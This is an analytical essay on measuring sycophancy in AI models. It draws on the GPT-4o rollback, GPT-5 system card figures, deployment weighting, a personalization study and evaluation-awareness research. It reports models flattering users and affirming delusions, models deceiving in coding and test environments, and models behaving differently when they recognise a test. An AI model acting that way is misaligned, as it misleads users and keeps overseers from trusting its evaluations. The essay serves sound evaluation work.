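In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found the new version flattering and far too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

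Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations "generally looked good", according to the company's post-mortem, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. These evaluations use a fixed set of prompts instead of live traffic. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

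OpenAI's release of the model was a false negative, because the model had become more sycophantic and OpenAI failed to act on it. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy. Its A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, and people may well like a model that flatters them, so a larger test would only have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely. Complete pooling, separate fitting and partial pooling all fail when the scores don't measure the property of interest.

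The testers' doubts were weak evidence, but they were about the right thing. Suppose one update in 20 contains a serious regression, and testers complain about 60 per cent of the bad updates and 10 per cent of the good ones. After a complaint, the probability of a regression is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24 per cent

Good scores on tests that don't measure sycophancy should leave this probability unchanged. It is well above 10 per cent, the threshold for holding back a release if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow the automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the testers.

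### What the GPT-5 figures can support

For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly. It graded the models' responses to conversations that resembled real traffic and used the grade as a reward in training. It then tested the models offline, on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke a bad response, and compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o in early A/B tests:

| Test | Model | Result (lower is better) |
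|---|---|---|
| Offline | GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| Offline | gpt-5-main, the fast model | 0.052 |
| Offline | gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 |
| Online, free users | gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 69% fall |
| Online, paid users | gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 75% fall |

OpenAI gives no number of prompts, no intervals and no breakdown by kind of sycophancy. It also doesn't define the offline scale. If the score is the share of responses that were sycophantic, and each model answered n prompts, the standard error of the gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main under complete pooling is

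√((0.145 × 0.855 + 0.052 × 0.948) / n)

The 9.3-percentage-point gap would be statistically significant with about 77 prompts. A developer of OpenAI's size surely used more than that, so sampling noise is not a serious objection to the main claim.

OpenAI also writes that gpt-5-thinking outperformed both of the other models. It leads gpt-5-main by 1.2 points, which by the same formula would be significant only with at least about 2,340 prompts. If the models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would need fewer. The number of prompts isn't known, so the order of the two GPT-5 models is unsettled.

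Separate fitting and partial pooling both need a score for each task, so neither is possible here. An outsider can still calculate how much the gap would have to vary between kinds of sycophancy for the general claim to fail. Suppose the test contained six kinds, equally represented, with unlimited prompts for each. The average gap would stay statistically significant for kinds in general as long as the gap's standard deviation across kinds was below about 8.9 points. At that limit, GPT-5 would be worse than GPT-4o on about 15 per cent of kinds.

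ELEPHANT provides some of the breakdown that OpenAI's single score lacks. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most of the paper's measures but accepted doubtful premises more often. The single score could easily have improved while that behaviour got worse.

In the same system card, OpenAI breaks down disallowed-content results by category, which reveals a statistically significant regression for gpt-5-main on threatening hate speech alongside improvements on requests for illicit advice. It also reports that gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than its predecessor on 10 of 11 types of obstacle in coding tasks. If the two models were equally deceptive and the types were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1 per cent of the time.

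OpenAI attributes several non-significant regressions in disallowed content to "natural noise in the evaluation". A non-significant result does not establish that a regression is noise, because it may be a false negative, especially in a category with few prompts. OpenAI also discusses significance category by category without mentioning a correction for the number of categories, so some of the significant results could be false positives.

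### Falls measured on live traffic

The online figures are the best evidence for OpenAI's main claim. An A/B test assigns users at random, so both models get a similar mix of people and topics. The offline score fell by 64 per cent, close to the falls of 69 and 75 per cent in live use. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over from the offline test to ordinary conversations.

That is encouraging, but it was an easy case because OpenAI trained and tested the model on messages that resembled the live traffic it later measured. A company that puts the model in a tutoring app with its own instructions is much further from the training conditions.

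The difference between free and paid users may be noise. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 5 per cent of responses and OpenAI had graded 1,000 responses from each group, gpt-5-main would have given about 16 sycophantic responses to free users and 13 to paid users. A difference of three responses is too small to show that the new model works better for paid users. The difference could be real if the sample was much larger, but readers can't tell from the percentages alone.

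A relative fall also doesn't show how common the behaviour was beforehand. A 69 per cent fall in sycophancy eliminates about seven sycophantic responses in every 100 if the original rate was 10 per cent, but fewer than one if it was 1 per cent.

### Sycophancy as one line among many

Later system cards often assess sycophancy as part of a model's wider behaviour. Anthropic described sycophancy as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 in a sentence that also mentioned hallucination, and added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, presumably ones that are too discouraging. The caveat matters because a model can lower its sycophancy rate by criticising everything, which would count as progress in a suite that measures only unwarranted agreement.

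Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares models on "overall misaligned behavior", where Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Sonnet 5. This measure combines several behaviours, and they moved in different directions. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Which model is better overall depends on the weight given to each behaviour, and a buyer who cares mainly about sycophancy needs a separate score for it.

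In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), no heading in the sections on safety, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring mentions sycophancy, although two mention deception. Sycophancy results could still appear under another heading. But unless developers repeat the same measure from one card to the next, readers can't tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

Developers allow for noise in some comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. A margin calculated from the number of prompts would cover only the kinds of prompt in the test, because benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different standard errors. A card would be more useful if it stated what its margins cover as well as how wide they are.

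### Why deployments are hard to pool

Once a model is in use, the groups are deployments. Partial pooling requires them to be exchangeable, and usually they are not.

Deployments differ in their users and in their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives the model before each conversation. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. OpenAI says such changes are easy to make but affect behaviour less than further training does. Anthropic found that its claude.ai system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so testing the model without that prompt would give an inaccurate score for the product.

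One product sometimes contains several models. In ChatGPT, a router sends each message to GPT-5's fast model or its reasoning model, and smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's published comparison of sycophancy covers the two larger models. If a smaller version handled a fifth of the messages and scored as badly as GPT-4o, while gpt-5-main handled the rest, the product's score would be 0.071 instead of 0.052. Two products can also share one underlying model with different safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

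Analysts also don't see a random sample of deployments. A developer can usually study its own chat app more easily than its customers' products, and people who enjoy being agreed with may choose more sycophantic products. If the most sycophantic deployments are the hardest to observe, partial pooling will shrink a new deployment's estimate towards an average that is too low.

Published rates are also hard to combine because they count different things:

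| Measurement | What counts as one observation | Groups shown separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, online | A response from the model | Free and paid users |
| Claude in personal guidance | A whole conversation | Topics |

A long conversation gives a model more chances to be sycophantic. If 1 per cent of responses were sycophantic, independently of one another, about 10 per cent of ten-response conversations would contain at least one. An analyst who compared one model's rate per response with another's rate per conversation could therefore find a roughly tenfold difference even if the models were identical.

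The measures of sycophancy may differ too. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the classifier in its guidance study checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The overall rate of 9 per cent therefore combines several of the behaviours that the previous section recommended keeping separate.

### Weighting by traffic

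The usual summary for a deployed model weights each group by its share of conversations. If v_k is the share of group k and r_k its sycophancy rate, then

overall rate = v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2 + …

This is the right figure for how often sycophancy happens across all conversations. It is a poor figure for finding a small deployment in trouble. Suppose two models each serve a general chat app with 95 per cent of the traffic and a companionship app with the other 5 per cent:

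| Deployment | Share of traffic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 95% | 5% | 6% |
| Companionship | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Overall | 100% | 6.25% | 6.20% |

The overall rates are nearly equal, though A is three times as sycophantic in the companionship app. If a product has 500 million weekly users, a deployment serving 5 per cent of them reaches 25 million people.

A change in traffic can also look like a change in the model. In Anthropic's guidance study, sycophancy was much more common in conversations about relationships and spirituality than in the rest. Suppose these two topics together made up a fifth of conversations and had an average rate of 28 per cent, while all other topics had a rate of 4.25 per cent, giving the overall rate of 9 per cent. If the two topics' share rose to three tenths, the overall rate would rise to 11.4 per cent without any change in Claude's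 behaviour. With 38,000 conversations in each period, the increase would be more than ten standard errors, and an analyst could mistakenly report a regression.

An analyst can prevent this by applying the same topic weights to both models or by running an A/B test. Both methods still produce an average, so the analyst also needs to report the rate for each deployment.

Small deployments again involve a trade-off between separate fitting and partial pooling. Suppose a hundred deployments all have a true sycophancy rate of 9 per cent, and an analyst grades 20 conversations from each. About three deployments will show a rate of 25 per cent or more by chance, and partial pooling would correctly shrink their estimates towards the mean. But if one deployment has a true rate of 40 per cent, and 8 of its 20 conversations are sycophantic, partial pooling will shrink its estimate too. With a common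 mean of 9 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points between deployments, the estimate would be about 23 per cent.

Grading 2,000 conversations from that deployment would bring the estimate back to almost 40. So it makes sense to use an initial pooled analysis to choose which deployments to sample more heavily before deciding that any of them is safe.

### A profile placed before the question

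Many assistants now remember facts about their users. OpenAI said in its GPT-4o post-mortem that user memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the effect of personal context on 14 models.

The SycoDrift dataset contains 3,298 messages written to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. The messages cover factual claims, moral questions, the users' beliefs about themselves, the users' own work and the nature of AI. Each claim is labelled as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. An automatic grader uses the label to decide whether a response agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

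Each model answered the same messages under 13 conditions. In the simplest comparison, the models received each message either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while adding a different user's profile made little difference. A test that attached profiles to messages at random would therefore have missed most of the increase.

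About 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier conversation with an invented user also raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points without any profile, even when someone else asked the question. The same length of unrelated science and coding discussion lowered it by 1.5 points. When such a discussion separated the profile from the question, the total increase was only 2.4 points. The labels "with memory" and "without memory" are therefore too coarse to describe two deployments, because the memory's content and its position in the context also matter.

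The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. This model-by-deployment interaction can change which of two models is better. If two models behaved equally well without profiles but reacted to them as differently as these two did, a developer could report a tie from its standard test while customers saw a gap of about 21 points.

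The average effect is estimated very precisely for these models. For the high-stakes messages alone, it is 6.99 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 6.39 to 7.60. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the messages while keeping the models fixed. An interval for models in general would also have to include the variation between models. Fourteen values from a normal distribution typically span about 3.4 standard deviations, so the range from 0.3 to 21.4 suggests a standard deviation of about 6 points. That would widen the interval to roughly 3.4 to 10.5. The calculation is rough, partly because models that almost never agree inappropriately can hardly have negative effects.

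Averaging over models also hid differences in how the stakes changed the profile's effect. The profile's average effect was almost the same for high-stakes messages (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94), but four models showed a larger effect when the stakes were high and three showed a smaller one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive, which is sensible with 14 models and no strong reason to predict which models would show a larger or smaller effect.

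Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test with synthetic users, and they deliberately balanced the messages, so these rates do not estimate how often people encounter sycophancy in daily use. Without any personal context, the average rate was 34.2 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6 per cent at medium openness and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open. Weighting the three levels equally gives an average of 21.6 per cent. If real users were closed 10 per cent of the time, moderately open 30 per cent and open 60 per cent, the average would be 16.8 per cent. To apply SycoDrift to a product, an analyst would need that product's mix of users and messages.

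### When gains in tests carry over

A good test result is useful to a buyer only if it predicts behaviour in the buyer's deployment. GPT-5's online figures show that it can, but training experiments suggest that it often doesn't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and checked them on a test of fictional dilemmas and in separate audits. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task from the test, reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

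The same improvement in a test score can mean different things depending on how the developer produced it. If a developer trains on prompts like those in a sycophancy suite, the suite no longer represents other tasks well, and its groups are no longer exchangeable with the deployments a buyer cares about. Adding more tasks in the same style would then give a very precise estimate of a gain that is mostly limited to the suite.

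Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives a similar assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement and he gives no figure for sycophancy, but he is describing his own company's models.

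A model can respond differently to the same claim in a test and in a conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, used simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Models that went along with these beliefs in conversation criticised them correctly when Luthra presented the same claims alone, so a suite of isolated questions would have missed the failure. Telling a model to be honest produced some disagreement, but the model went back to affirming the beliefs within a few turns. The samples were small, and most of the experiments used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

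Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic analysis of its models' internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema finds the wording of these results confusing and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

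The missing estimate could greatly affect comparisons between models. Suppose both models were sycophantic in 10 per cent of their audit transcripts, but never in those that awareness had shaped. In the remaining transcripts, the rate would be 17.5 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 14.7 per cent for Opus 5, so the equal overall rates would hide a gap of almost 3 points. This assumption is extreme, and awareness could instead increase sycophancy if a model inferred that the test rewarded agreement.

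Pooling can also create false evidence that a model behaves better because it knows it is being tested. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research ran GPT-5 in 24 test environments and found that, across all the environments together, it deceived less often when it mentioned being tested. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* explains that this pattern came from differences between the environments, and that there was no consistent relationship within them.

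A small invented example shows how this can happen, with 100 runs in each of two environments:

| Environment | Runs that mention a test | Deception in those runs | Deception in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Merged | 50 | 16% | 28% |

Awareness of being tested makes no difference to the rate of deception in either environment, but when the data are pooled, deception is much less common in runs where the model mentions a test. Apollo Research withdrew its earlier interpretation after analysing each environment separately. It still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in use, because GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of the runs.
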